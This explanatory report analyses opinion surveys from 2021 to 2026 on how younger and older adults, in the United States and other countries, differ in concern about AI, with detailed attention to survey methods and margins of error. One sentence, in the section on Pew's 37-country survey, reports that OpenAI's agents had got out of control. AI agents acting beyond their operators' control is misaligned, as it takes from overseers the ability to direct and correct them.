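# Age and attitudes to AI risk: how young and old differ, and why young heavy users have mixed feelings

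## What surveys measure when they compare age groups

Younger and older people see the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) differently, and the differences have changed quickly. The risks range from lost jobs, fraud and false information to possible human extinction caused by advanced AI. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys, in which pollsters ask a sample of adults the same questions and compare the answers by age. For several years, older adults in American surveys worried more about AI and younger adults used it more. Younger adults still use it far more, but they are now nearly as likely to be worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that in 2021, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 43% of those aged 65 and over. By June 2026 the figures were 55% and 59%,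 which Pew described as on par.

### Age groups, birth cohorts and generations

An age group is the set of people in a given age range at the time of a survey, such as 18 to 29. Its membership changes every year as some people turn 30 and others turn 18. A birth cohort is the set of people born in the same span of years, and they stay in it as they age. A woman who was 28 in 2021 belonged to the 18-to-29 group that year. In 2026 she is 33, and the Pew Research Center would count her among the 30-to-49s, but she is still in the cohort born in the early 1990s.

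This turnover matters even over a few years. Adults aged 18 to 29 in 2021 were born between about 1992 and 2003. Those aged 18 to 29 in 2026 were born between about 1997 and 2008, so five of the twelve birth years are new. Some of the rise from 31% to 55% may therefore come from newcomers who were still at school in 2021, rather than from the same young people growing more worried.

A generation is a named birth cohort, and pollsters choose where it begins and ends. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts adults born from 1997 to 2008 as Gen Z and those born from 1981 to 1996 as Millennials. Gen Z adults happen to match the 18-to-29 age group almost exactly in 2026, but only in that year. In 2021, the older members of that age group were Millennials.

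Pew Research Center's *Age and generations*, a chapter on survey methods, calls the drawing of generational lines "fairly arbitrary". In a 2015 Pew survey, only 40% of the adults classed as Millennials thought of themselves as Millennials. In May 2023 Pew said it would stop using the standard generation labels by default, mainly because it lacked comparable data. To show that a generation is distinctive, a researcher has to compare it with earlier generations at the same age, which takes decades of similar data. Pew's older surveys were done by telephone, and its tests found that on many topics people answer differently by telephone and online. Pew also objected that a typical generation spans 15 to 18 years and contains people with little in common. It added that young adults may hold different views for reasons other than when they were born, such as being more racially diverse.

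Pew still compares age groups, and researchers studying attitudes to AI have little alternative, because chatbots only reached a mass public in late 2022. A single survey can show that young and old people differ, but not whether the difference is due to age itself, birth cohort or recent events.

The boundaries between age groups are also arbitrary. Pew and several other pollsters divide adults at 30, 50 and 65. An October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and the research company Ipsos used different boundaries. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 65% of adults under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of older Americans, defined here as those aged 40 and over.

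### Concern, expected harm, regulation and use

The size of the age gap in 2026 depends heavily on whether the pollster measured concern about AI, expected harm from it, support for regulating it, or use of it. Headline writers often conflate these four, but concern is a feeling, expected harm is a forecast, support for regulation is a view about policy, and use is behaviour.

Adults under 30 (55%) and those aged 65 and over (59%) differed by only 4 points on Pew's June question about concern, a gap small enough to be chance. They differed more on expected harm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reported that in June and July 47% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next ten years, against 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the same survey, 74% of the younger group and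 70% of the older said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The widest gap was in use. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reported from a February Pew survey that 66% of adults under 30 used AI chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over.

Individuals can also expect AI to do good and still want more regulation. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), 43% of the few people who expected AI's impact to be very positive said the government had done too little, compared with 83% of those who expected a very negative impact. Pessimists are more likely to want rules, but wanting rules is weak evidence of pessimism, since people also want medicines regulated without expecting them to do harm.

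Forecasts also depend on whether people are asked about society or themselves. Among Pew's under-30s, 48% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years and 37% expected it to be bad for them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 21% of those aged 65 and over were not sure what AI would do to society, against 8% of those under 30. This difference inflates the age gap in Pew's figures. Among all respondents, 48% of the youngest and 35% of the oldest expected harm to society, a gap of 13 points. Excluding those who were unsure, the shares are about 52% and 44%, and the gap shrinks to 8 points. The same adjustment barely changes Annenberg's 17-point gap, because fewer of its older respondents were unsure.

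### Combined and separate questions

Pew asks a single question about whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% were more concerned, 9% more excited and 37% equally both (Pew Research Center, 2026). In March, Quinnipiac asked separate questions about excitement and concern over AI, and found that 80% were very or somewhat concerned and 35% were very or somewhat excited.

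Pew asks people to weigh their excitement about AI against their concern, while Quinnipiac asks about each separately. About one American in eleven is more excited than concerned in Pew's result, and more than one in three is excited in Quinnipiac's. Both results can be right about the same people. A student who is very concerned about AI and somewhat excited by it would tell Pew that she is more concerned than excited, so her excitement would not be recorded. Quinnipiac would count her as both excited and concerned. In Quinnipiac's survey, 80% were concerned and 35% were excited, which adds up to 115%, so at least 15% must have said they were both. Pew's "equally" answer groups people who have strong hopes and strong fears with people who have no strong feelings. Measuring ambivalence, the holding of strong positive and strong negative views at once, requires separate questions.

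The combined question also makes trends harder to interpret. Someone whose excitement fades while their concern stays the same will move from "equally" to "more concerned than excited". A pollster who asks only the combined question cannot tell them from someone who has become more afraid. The start of Pew's series is also less reliable for comparison, because the 2021 question opened with a short definition of AI programs that Pew dropped afterwards. That change cannot explain the steepest rise in the "more concerned" share, from 38% of all adults in December 2022 to 52% the following summer, because the rise came after it.

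Whether the pollster offers a middle answer matters just as much. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on a survey run with Bentley University, reported that 39% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good. But Gallup let people say that AI did equal amounts of each, and 52% chose that answer. Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives and offered only two answers, more good or more harm, and 55% chose harm. The 16-point difference between the two results doesn't show that opinion changed. Comparisons over time are safest within one pollster's series, where the question stays the same.

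### How the main surveys choose their respondents

In a random sample, also called a probability sample, the pollster selects people by chance from a list that covers nearly everyone. Pew recruits for its American Trends Panel, a standing group of people who take its surveys, by mailing randomly chosen addresses and inviting the adult in each household whose birthday is next. Ipsos (2026) describes a similar method for its KnowledgePanel. Quinnipiac's interviewers call randomly generated phone numbers. YouGov uses opt-in samples, in which people volunteer, usually by signing up on a website, and the pollster selects and weights them to resemble the population.

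| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Adults surveyed | Mode | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, American Trends Panel | 17–23 February; 22–28 June | 5,119; 3,488 | Online, some by telephone | Random |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | – | – | Online panel | Random |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 17 February–20 March; 16 June–19 July | 1,330; 1,320 | Online, some by telephone | Random |
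| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | October | – | Online panel | Random |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 19–23 March | 1,397 | Telephone, live interviewers | Random |
| YouGov, alone and with CBS News | 1–5 April; 13–15 May | 1,082; 2,064 | Online | Opt-in |

Annenberg surveyed citizens only, and 1,241 people answered both of its waves, which makes it possible to follow individuals.

News organisations disagree about opt-in samples, which are made up of people who sign up to answer questions online. ABC News rejects them as falling short of its standards for validity and reliability, while CBS News commissions YouGov, which uses them. People who sign up may be more at ease with technology than others, which is a particular problem for a survey about AI. Random panels can have the same problem, because most of the people approached never take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026)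 gives the losses at each stage: 12% of the people approached answered the recruitment survey, 74% of those invited agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the panel members selected for that survey completed it. The cumulative response rate is therefore about 3%. Pew weights the respondents to match the population on age, education, race, voting and how often people go online. Weighting by internet use helps here, but Pew cannot weight for feelings about AI because no census records them.

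A surprising result from an opt-in poll is not always caused by the sample. CBS News (2026) reported from its YouGov poll that younger people were less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, whereas Quinnipiac found Gen Z the most likely to expect this. But Gallup's random panel also found that fewer adults under 30 expected it (75%) than adults aged 45 to 59 (84%).

### Margins of error for age groups

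A poll's margin of error describes how far chance in choosing respondents could have moved a result. Pollsters normally state it at 95% confidence, meaning that if they repeated the survey many times, the ranges they reported would contain the true figure about 95 times in 100. The published margin almost always refers to the whole sample. In Annenberg's summer wave, it was 3.5 points either way for all 1,320 respondents, but the margin is much wider for the 213 who were under 30.

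The margin of error for Annenberg's 213 young adults is roughly plus or minus 9 points at 95% confidence. Weighting makes some respondents count for more than others, which reduces precision. The design effect measures this loss, and Annenberg put it at 1.67 for the full sample. If it is the same for young adults, the 213 provide only as much information as 213 ÷ 1.67, or about 128, people chosen by simple random sampling. The standard error of a percentage near 50% is then √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 128), or about 4.4 points, and multiplying by 1.96 for 95% confidence gives about 8.7 points. The true design effect for young adults could differ somewhat, but the estimate is probably close, because another pollster, the AP-NORC Center (2026), gave a margin of 9.0 points for a subgroup of 214.

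Between Annenberg's spring and summer waves, the share of adults under 30 who expected a negative impact from AI fell from 53% to 47%. The margin of error on this change is wider than on either percentage because both are uncertain. It would be about 12 points if the two samples were independent, but most people answered both times, which reduces the noise. For the full sample, comparing the same individuals narrowed Annenberg's margin on this question from 4.8 points to 3.7. A similar reduction among adults under 30 would bring their margin down to about 9 points, so the 6-point fall could still be due to chance.

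The direction of the 17-point gap between the youngest and oldest adults is clear, but its size is uncertain. The margin of error is about 7.5 points for the 289 respondents aged 65 and over and about 11 points for the difference between the two groups, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 28 points. The 4-point gap on regulation is well within the margin of error.

Larger samples allow finer comparisons. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) gives margins of error of 4.3 points for the 723 respondents under 30 in its February survey and 3.0 points for the 1,290 aged 65 and over. Pew's June sample was about a third smaller, which implies a margin of about 5 points for the youngest group. On that basis, the June figures for concern among adults under 30 (55%) and those aged 30 to 49 (51%) are statistically indistinguishable. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026)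 supplies margins for subgroups only on request, so its figures by generation are harder to judge. Gallup's article reports an 11-point rise in one year in the share of under-30s who see more harm than good, but its text gives no sample size from which to work out a margin.

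## How concern differs by age in the United States, 2021 to 2026

Until 2024, American surveys provided good evidence that older people feared AI more than younger people did. In mid-2026, adults aged 65 and over were still the most likely to say that AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, but the gap between them and adults under 30 was so small that it could be due to chance. On most questions about the harm AI will do, adults under 30 had become the most negative age group.

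### Pew's series from 2021 to 2026

Pew has asked American adults its combined question six times. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage who were more concerned than excited, and the second is the percentage who were more excited than concerned. Nearly everyone else said they felt both equally.

| Survey | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31 / 25 | 34 / 21 | 41 / 13 | 43 / 11 |
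| December 2022 | 29 / 19 | 34 / 18 | 43 / 14 | 45 / 10 |
| July–August 2023 | 42 / 17 | 48 / 13 | 59 / 7 | 61 / 4 |
| August 2024 | 39 / 19 | 47 / 14 | 56 / 7 | 59 / 4 |
| June 2025 | 47 / 14 | 48 / 15 | 52 / 7 | 56 / 4 |
| June 2026 | 55 / 11 | 51 / 12 | 47 / 8 | 59 / 4 |

In 2021 and 2022, concern rose with age. In the eight months between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, it rose by 13 points among adults under 30, 14 among those aged 30 to 49, and 16 in both older groups. This was nearly all of the increase for people aged 30 and over. Concern has since stayed between 56% and 61% among those aged 65 and over, and has risen slightly, from 48% to 51%, among those aged 30 to 49. Among adults under 30, it fell back to 39% in 2024 and then rose by 8 points a year for two years.

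The gap in concern between the youngest and oldest adults widened from 12 points in 2021 to 20 points in August 2024, then narrowed to 9 points in 2025 and 4 points in 2026. Nearly all of the narrowing took place in two years, so comparing only the first and last surveys would give the false impression of a slow convergence over five years.

Among adults aged 50 to 64, by contrast, concern fell in three consecutive surveys, from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, making them the least concerned age group. Pew's article does not discuss this fall, but it is too large to be chance, since the margin of error for this group is probably about 4 points. The share who were more excited than concerned was 8% in 2026, about the same as in 2023, while the share who felt both equally, or gave no answer, grew from about 34% to 45%.

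As a result, concern no longer rises steadily with age. Adults aged 50 to 64 are 12 points less concerned than those aged 65 and over, and 8 points less concerned than those under 30, although the 8-point difference is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

Excitement fell in all four age groups, and most among the young. The share of adults under 30 who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026. Of the 24-point rise in their concern, about 14 points correspond to this fall and about 10 to a fall in the share who felt both equally. These are net changes, and individuals may have moved in any direction. Among the oldest adults, only 4% were more excited than concerned in 2026. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 11% and 4%, which is the clearest remaining contrast between the youngest and oldest adults on Pew's question.

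### Forecasts of harm

In February 2026, Pew asked respondents what impact AI would have over the next 20 years, first on society and then on themselves. The figures below are percentages. Most of the respondents not included in them expected equal amounts of good and bad.

| Expected impact | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society: negative | 48 | 39 | 38 | 35 |
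| On society: positive | 14 | 17 | 18 | 15 |
| On society: not sure | 8 | 12 | 12 | 21 |
| On them personally: negative | 37 | 30 | 28 | 28 |
| On them personally: positive | 20 | 26 | 24 | 17 |
| On them personally: not sure | 12 | 17 | 19 | 29 |

Pessimism about society is 9 points higher among under-30s than in the next group, and the three older groups are within 4 points of one another. Optimism about society hardly varies with age, but the share of people who have no forecast does.

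In 2023, adults aged 18 to 29 were 10 percentage points less likely than US adults overall to say AI did more harm than good, but by 2026 they were 8 points more likely, according to Gallup's surveys with Bentley University. The share of young adults who said this was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Among all adults, it was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. If young adults make up about a fifth of all adults, the share among people aged 30 and over must have been roughly 42% in 2023, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, which is no higher at the end of the period than at the start.

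Young adults' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell. Between 2025 and 2026, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat dropped from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell only from 31% to 27%.

In the October 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, which left less room for a middle position, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. ABC News reports that 65% of adults under 30 called it bad, compared with 59% of those in their thirties and 53% of those aged 40 and over. The pollsters interviewed 2,545 adults and put some questions to only half of them. Even if only half were asked this one, the margin of error on the 12-point difference between the youngest and oldest groups would be only about 7 or 8 points. The published figures group together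 everyone aged 40 and over, so they cannot confirm the dip in concern that Pew found among people in their fifties and early sixties.

Young adults' pessimism is also more intense. In Annenberg's summer survey, 30% of the youngest adults and 14% of the oldest expected AI to have a "very negative" impact, which accounts for nearly all of the 17-point gap in expected harm between the two groups. Almost equal shares (17% and 16%) expected a "somewhat negative" impact. The oldest adults were also about twice as likely as the youngest to expect a positive impact (21% to 11%). Pew found no such difference in optimism about society, perhaps because it asked about the next 20 years and Annenberg asked about the next ten.

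Annenberg also asked about AI's effect on 13 areas of life, seven in the spring and six in the summer. In every area, adults under 30 were more likely to expect harm than those aged 65 and over. The gap was smallest for personal privacy, where 72% of the younger group and 64% of the older group expected a negative effect. It was 21 points for the creative arts and 22 for education. Medical research was the only area where more Americans expected benefit than harm, but 25% of adults under 30 expected harm there, compared with 9% of those aged 65 and over.

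The widest differences were over environmental protection (67% against 35%) and household utility costs (53% against 25%). Both are common concerns about data centres, the large buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that 70% of adults under 30 opposed new data centres in their area, compared with 57% of those aged 65 and over. In the October poll, the figures were 80% and 69%, according to The Pulse of NH. Some of young adults' opposition to AI may therefore be about its use of electricity and land rather than what AI systems themselves might do.

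A Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters in April 2026 shows a similar but weaker pattern. It asked whether AI helps or hurts in six areas, including privacy, the national economy and people's own lives. More voters under 30 said "hurts" than "helps" in all six. The same was true of voters aged 65 and over in every area except America's ability to compete with other countries. The two groups were too small to tell with much confidence which was more negative.

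Not every poll has found young adults gloomier about AI. In a February poll by YouGov for *The Economist*, 22% of adults aged 18 to 29 expected AI to have a positive effect on the economy, compared with 17% of all adults (Draeger, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). In a May poll, YouGov (2026) found young adults more likely than older ones to believe AI would produce economic gains for everyone, but also more likely to fear for jobs they depend on. In *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), CBS News concluded from a September YouGov survey that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

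All three of these polls used YouGov's opt-in samples. Pew, Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos, which found the young most negative, all recruit respondents at random. On the economy, polls using the two methods had opposite results within weeks of each other. In Annenberg's spring survey, 16% of adults under 30 expected a positive effect, compared with 19% of all adults. The contrast could be because young people who volunteer for polls are unusually at ease with technology, but the differences are small and the pollsters also worded their questions differently. The random samples deserve more weight here because four organisations separately reached the same result.

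### Why the oldest adults are concerned but forecast less harm

In June 2026, 59% of adults aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI. In February, only 35% of this age group had expected AI to do society more harm than good. Unless opinion changed a great deal in those four months, about a quarter of the group were more concerned than excited but did not expect more harm than good. The two figures are much closer among adults under 30, at 55% and 48%.

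Part of the reason is that the two questions offered different answers. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) shows that the concern question had no "not sure" option, and only 1% of respondents skipped it. The question about society did offer "not sure", and 21% of the oldest adults chose it. Someone who has little idea where AI is heading can answer "not sure" about society, but still has to choose between concern and excitement. Many such people would presumably lean towards concern about a new technology that they do not use.

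People can also be "more concerned than excited" about AI without being very concerned. The category includes both a retired man who feels mildly uneasy about AI and sees nothing in it for himself, and someone who expects a catastrophe. Only 4% of the oldest adults are more excited than concerned, so mild unease may account for much of the 59% who are more concerned. Predicting that AI will do more harm than good requires a firmer judgement, and young people are more likely than older people to make that prediction.

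When people who were not sure are excluded, the oldest adults are as likely as the two middle groups to expect AI to harm society, but less likely than the under-30s. On the same basis, 42% of the youngest adults and 39% of the oldest expect AI to have a negative effect on themselves, compared with about 35% in the two middle groups. Most of the age gap in personal pessimism therefore comes from the 29% of older people who were not sure how AI would affect them. Pew's 20-year horizon may contribute to this uncertainty, because a 75-year-old would have to predict AI's effect on her life up to the age of 95.

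### What "not sure" means among older adults

Leaving out people who answered "not sure" assumes that, if pressed, they would answer much as everyone else does. They might instead be worried but reluctant to commit themselves. Even if every "not sure" were counted as a forecast of harm to society, the oldest adults would only draw level with the youngest, at 56% for both those aged 65 and over (35 plus 21) and those under 30 (48 plus 8). On personal impact, the same count would put the oldest adults ahead, by 57% to 49%.

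Most of the evidence suggests that older people who answer "not sure" lack information. Pew found that 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about AI chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over. The share who had heard at least a little was 89% among people aged 50 to 64 and 70% in the oldest group. Between the same two groups, the share unsure about AI's effect on society rose from 12% to 21%, though comparing four age groups cannot prove that one change causes the other.

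People who use AI less are also more likely to be unsure about its impact on the country. In Annenberg's summer survey, 15% of people who had not used AI in the past month were unsure, against 5% of those who had used it many times or almost every day. In the spring the figures were 23% and 5%. Older adults are more than twice as likely as the under-30s to be non-users, at 34% and 15% in the summer. If people at each level of use were equally unsure at every age, the difference in use alone would make the oldest group about 2 points more unsure than the youngest. The actual differences were 3 points in the summer and 5 in the spring, so lack of use could account for roughly half, though chance could easily distort differences this small.

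How often older people are unsure also depends on the subject. Of Annenberg's respondents aged 65 and over, 36% did not know how AI would affect competition with China and 35% did not know how it would affect household utility costs. Only 10% were unsure about personal privacy, and 64% expected AI to harm it. If older people were answering "not sure" to avoid voicing a worry, they would be unlikely to voice one so often about privacy. On China, 33% of under-30s were also unsure, which suggests that the question was difficult.

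However, people who lack information can also be worried. Annenberg's non-users were the most often unsure, yet 54% of them expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of frequent users. An older non-user who says "not sure" may therefore lean towards pessimism more than the average adult does. If so, the true age gap in expected harm is somewhat narrower than the published one. A follow-up question asking unsure respondents which way they leaned would show whether this is so. Annenberg's data might also show it, through the summer answers of those who were unsure in the spring, but the published report does not include that comparison.

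### The pace of AI and its regulation

Young and old Americans hold similar views on whether AI is developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 63% of adults said it was advancing too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. The share who said "too quickly" was between 61% and 65% in every age group. The age gap was wider on whether AI would harm society, where adults under 30 and the oldest adults differed by 13 points.

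Other pollsters have found age differences, but in opposite directions. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a September survey by the AP-NORC Center in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and people under 30 were more concerned than those aged 60 and over. Pointer (2026), in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*, gives the figures for these two age groups as 70% and 60%. In YouGov's polls, older people objected more. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, which appears to describe the May poll, reports that 79% of adults aged 65 and over said AI was advancing too quickly, the highest of any age group, while a third of younger adults thought the pace was about right. When YouGov asked again at the end of May, 28% of adults under 45 and 18% of those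 older were content with the pace.

Pew's "not sure" option might explain part of its disagreement with YouGov. If the unsure were mostly older people who would have said "too quickly" when pressed, a poll without that option would show more objection among the old. But AP-NORC's published answers also leave almost no room for unsure respondents, and its age gap is in the opposite direction. A 10-point gap is also not much larger than AP-NORC's margin of error for a single group of about 200 people. In all of these polls, a majority of each reported age group said that AI is moving too fast, and together the polls give no good reason to think that either the young or the old hold this view more strongly. A Fox News poll of registered voters at the end of 2025 found similar agreement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten preferred careful development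 to a rapid advance meant to keep ahead of countries like China, with majorities in every group.

Support for regulation varies more with age, but it doesn't rise or fall steadily. In the summer, Annenberg found that 74% of adults under 30 said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 64% of those aged 30 to 49, 67% of those aged 50 to 64, and 70% of the oldest group. In the spring, the figures were 70%, 57%, 65% and 73%. The highest figure was therefore among the oldest adults in the spring and the youngest in the summer, a change that could be due to chance. Adults aged 30 to 49 had the lowest figure in both surveys. They were also the most likely to say that the government had done too much, although only 12% of them did.

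## Whether the same age pattern appears in other countries

In the median country, older adults are still more likely than young adults to be mainly concerned about AI, and young adults are more likely to be equally concerned and excited. The claim that older people fear AI more is therefore truer of much of the world than it now is of the United States. But it no longer holds in Sweden, and in Britain it doesn't hold among people who use chatbots equally often.

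### Pew's survey of 37 countries

Pew Research Center surveyed 42,151 adults in 36 countries between 8 February and 13 May 2026, and added results from its February and June surveys in the United States. Gallup, Langer Research Associates and the Social Research Centre directed the interviews by telephone, in person or online. Pew asked everyone the same combined question about concern and excitement that it uses in its US surveys.

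Pew was able to compare adults aged 18 to 34 with those aged 50 and over in 36 of the 37 countries. These age groups are broader than the ones in its American series. In the United States, the 50-and-over group combines people aged 50 to 64, who are the least concerned Americans, with those aged 65 and over, who are the most concerned. A similar split could exist in other countries without showing up in these figures.

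For each age group and answer, Pew reported the median share across countries, so Sri Lanka counts as much as India. By this measure, adults aged 50 and over were more likely than under-35s to be mainly concerned. Under-35s were more likely to be equally concerned and excited, and more likely to be mainly excited. Equal concern and excitement was the most common answer among under-35s in more than half of the countries.

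Countries vary a good deal around the median. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that in 15 countries, people aged 50 and over were more likely than under-35s to be mainly concerned. These include Australia, Brazil, Japan and Poland and, according to the Financial Express, Greece, Hungary and Italy. In the other 21 countries, the older group was not measurably more concerned, though some of these countries may have real gaps that the survey was too small to detect. The average sample was about 1,170 people, so in a typical country a difference of less than about 8 percentage points between the two age groups could be due to chance.

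People who gave no answer also affect the comparison. In many countries, people who knew less about AI were less likely to answer the question, and older people generally knew less. Suppose that 40% of a country's older adults are mainly concerned and 10% do not answer. Then 44% of those who do answer are mainly concerned. Among people with an opinion, the published figures may therefore understate how much more concerned older people are than young people.

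The survey measured opinion in the spring. The Hungarian news site 444 points out in *Nálunk is nőtt az AI miatt aggódók aránya* (2026) that the interviews ended before the public learned that OpenAI's agents had got out of control, after which fear of AI became more prominent in public debate. Pew collected its American figures on concern in late June, about six weeks after interviews ended elsewhere.

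### How the age gap closed in Sweden

In 2025, 24% of Swedes under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 36% of those aged 50 and over. A year later, Pew found that these shares had risen to 45% in the younger group and 43% in the older. The 2-point difference is far too small to show that young Swedes are now the more concerned group, but the 12-point gap from 2025 has disappeared.

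The rise among young people in Sweden is unlikely to be due to chance. If Sweden's samples were close to the survey's average size and about a quarter of respondents were under 35, the margin of error on the 21-point rise is roughly 9 points. The 14-point change in the gap is less certain. Its margin is about 12 points because it depends on four percentages rather than two.

New members of the age group cannot explain much of the rise either. The 18-to-34 group covers 17 birth years, and only one leaves and one enters each year. Even if every new 18-year-old were mainly concerned and nobody who turned 35 had been, the share of the group who were mainly concerned would rise by only about 6 points. Most of the increase must have come from Swedes who were under 35 in both years.

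Concern among all Swedish adults rose by 9 points, the largest increase Pew recorded in any country that year. If under-35s are about a quarter of Swedish adults and people aged 50 and over about half, these two groups account for nearly all of the increase, and concern among Swedes aged 35 to 49 can hardly have changed overall. In the United States, the age gap closed because concern among under-35s rose from 40% to 55% between 2024 and 2026, while it stayed level or fell among older Americans. Concern among young Swedes rose by more in half the time, and it caught up with concern among older Swedes even though that was rising too.

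### Other countries where concern rose

Pew has comparable data for 2025 and 2026 from 24 countries besides the United States. It found that concern about AI rose among under-35s in five of them and among people aged 50 and over in five. In Sweden and Poland, it rose in both age groups. In the table, a dash means that Pew reported no measurable rise.

| Country | All adults (points) | Aged 18–34 | Aged 50 and over | Income group |
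|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | +9 | Rose | Rose | High |
| Poland | +8 | Rose | Rose | High |
| Australia | +4 | Rose | – | High |
| Brazil | – | Rose | – | Middle |
| Japan | – | Rose | – | High |
| Netherlands | +7 | – | Rose | High |
| Hungary | +6 | – | Rose | High |
| France | – | – | Rose | High |

Concern rose among young people in five of the 24 countries, more than chance would normally produce. If opinion had not changed anywhere, 24 comparisons at the usual 95% confidence level would still show about one apparent change, which could as easily be a fall as a rise. But the rise among young people wasn't worldwide. In France, Hungary and the Netherlands, only the older group became measurably more concerned, and Pew reported no rise in either group in the other 16 countries.

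The five countries where concern rose among the young have little obvious in common. Four of them are rich, but Brazil is not. Concern is generally higher in richer countries. Pew Research Center's *Concerns about AI are especially widespread in high-income countries* (2026) gives a median of 40% mainly concerned in high-income countries and 31% in middle-income ones. But in France, Hungary and the Netherlands, which are also high-income, concern rose among the old instead. Pew also found that national income is much more closely related to expectations about jobs and inequality than to concern.

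The five countries also started and ended with different age gaps. Sweden's gap disappeared, while older people in Poland, Brazil, Japan and Australia are still more likely than the young to be mainly concerned. In Poland and Sweden the whole country grew more worried, so young people there may have become more worried along with everyone else, though faster in Sweden. In Brazil and Japan national opinion barely changed, which suggests that something affected young people in particular, though surveys taken only a year apart can't show what it was.

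### Having heard of AI

Pew found that in all 36 countries with data by age, under-35s were more likely than people aged 50 and over to have heard or read a lot about AI. The gap was at least 30 percentage points in 19 countries. It was 51 points in Spain (67% compared with 16%) and 19 points in the United States.

Pew Research Center's *Who has heard or read a lot about AI* (2026) describes a similar divide in Chile, Greece, the Philippines and South Korea, where most under-35s had heard a lot about AI, compared with about a fifth or fewer of the older group. The divide is widening in some countries. In Indonesia, the share who had heard a lot rose by 19 percentage points in a year among young people but did not change among older people.

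In the median country, young people are less likely than old people to be mainly concerned about AI, and more likely to be mainly excited or equally concerned and excited. In many countries, people who have heard more about AI are also less likely to be mainly concerned. In Germany, Pew found that 26% of those who had heard a lot about AI were mainly concerned, compared with 41% of those who had heard little or nothing. Those who had heard a lot were more likely to be equally concerned and excited (59% against 51%) or mainly excited (15% against 8%).

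If the 15-point German difference in concern applied in Spain, and age had no effect of its own, Spain's 51-point gap in awareness would make older Spaniards about 8 points more likely than young ones to be mainly concerned (0.51 × 15). The same rough calculation gives about 3 points for the United States. Part of the age gap in attitudes abroad may therefore arise because fewer older people have heard of AI, and Americans may differ less by age partly because so many older Americans have heard of it.

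The calculation probably exaggerates the effect of awareness. Germans who have heard a lot about AI also tend to be younger and better educated, so the 15 points include some of the effect of age itself. Awareness also varies with income. In Spain, half of higher-income people had heard a lot about AI, compared with a quarter of lower-income people. Enthusiasm may also lead to awareness, since people who like a technology have more reason to read about it.

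Awareness also doesn't explain changes in concern over time. Pew found that Americans were almost twice as likely to have heard a lot about AI in 2026 as in 2022, yet they became more concerned over the same period. In Hungary, the share of young people who had heard a lot rose by 19 points in a year, with no measurable rise in their concern. Concern presumably depends on what people hear about AI as well as how much they hear.

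Awareness is an even less likely explanation for expectations about inequality. In the United States, 56% of under-35s said AI would widen the gap between rich and poor, compared with 38% of those aged 50 and over, and the young were also more likely to expect this in Australia, Canada, Poland and Singapore. In Argentina, Chile, Hungary, Italy and Peru, however, older people were more likely to expect it, even though fewer of them had heard a lot about AI. If awareness were the main reason, the young should be more likely to expect it almost everywhere. National circumstances, such as how unequal people already think their country is, may matter more.

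### Comparing people who are alike in other ways

Pew's tables compare whole age groups, which also differ in education, politics and use of AI. Regression, a statistical method, estimates how much an outcome differs between people who differ in one trait but are alike in the others. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) applies it to a December 2025 survey of 2,002 British adults about AI chatbots. Respondents answered separate questions about whether they felt enthusiastic about the benefits and whether they felt worried about the risks. They also placed themselves on a scale from 0 (chatbots will create more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms).

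The table gives the estimated effect of each trait with the others held constant. An odds ratio below 1 means the trait goes with lower odds of giving that answer. An asterisk marks results that could be due to chance.

| Trait | Points on the 0–100 scale | Odds ratio: enthusiastic | Odds ratio: worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten more years of age | +1.65 | 0.97* | 0.88 |
| Uses chatbots at least weekly | +18.90 | 6.82 | 0.35 |
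| University degree | +0.18* | 0.96* | 1.17* |
| Male | +7.35 | 1.28 | 0.71 |
| Ten points further right politically | +1.07 | 1.12 | 0.92 |

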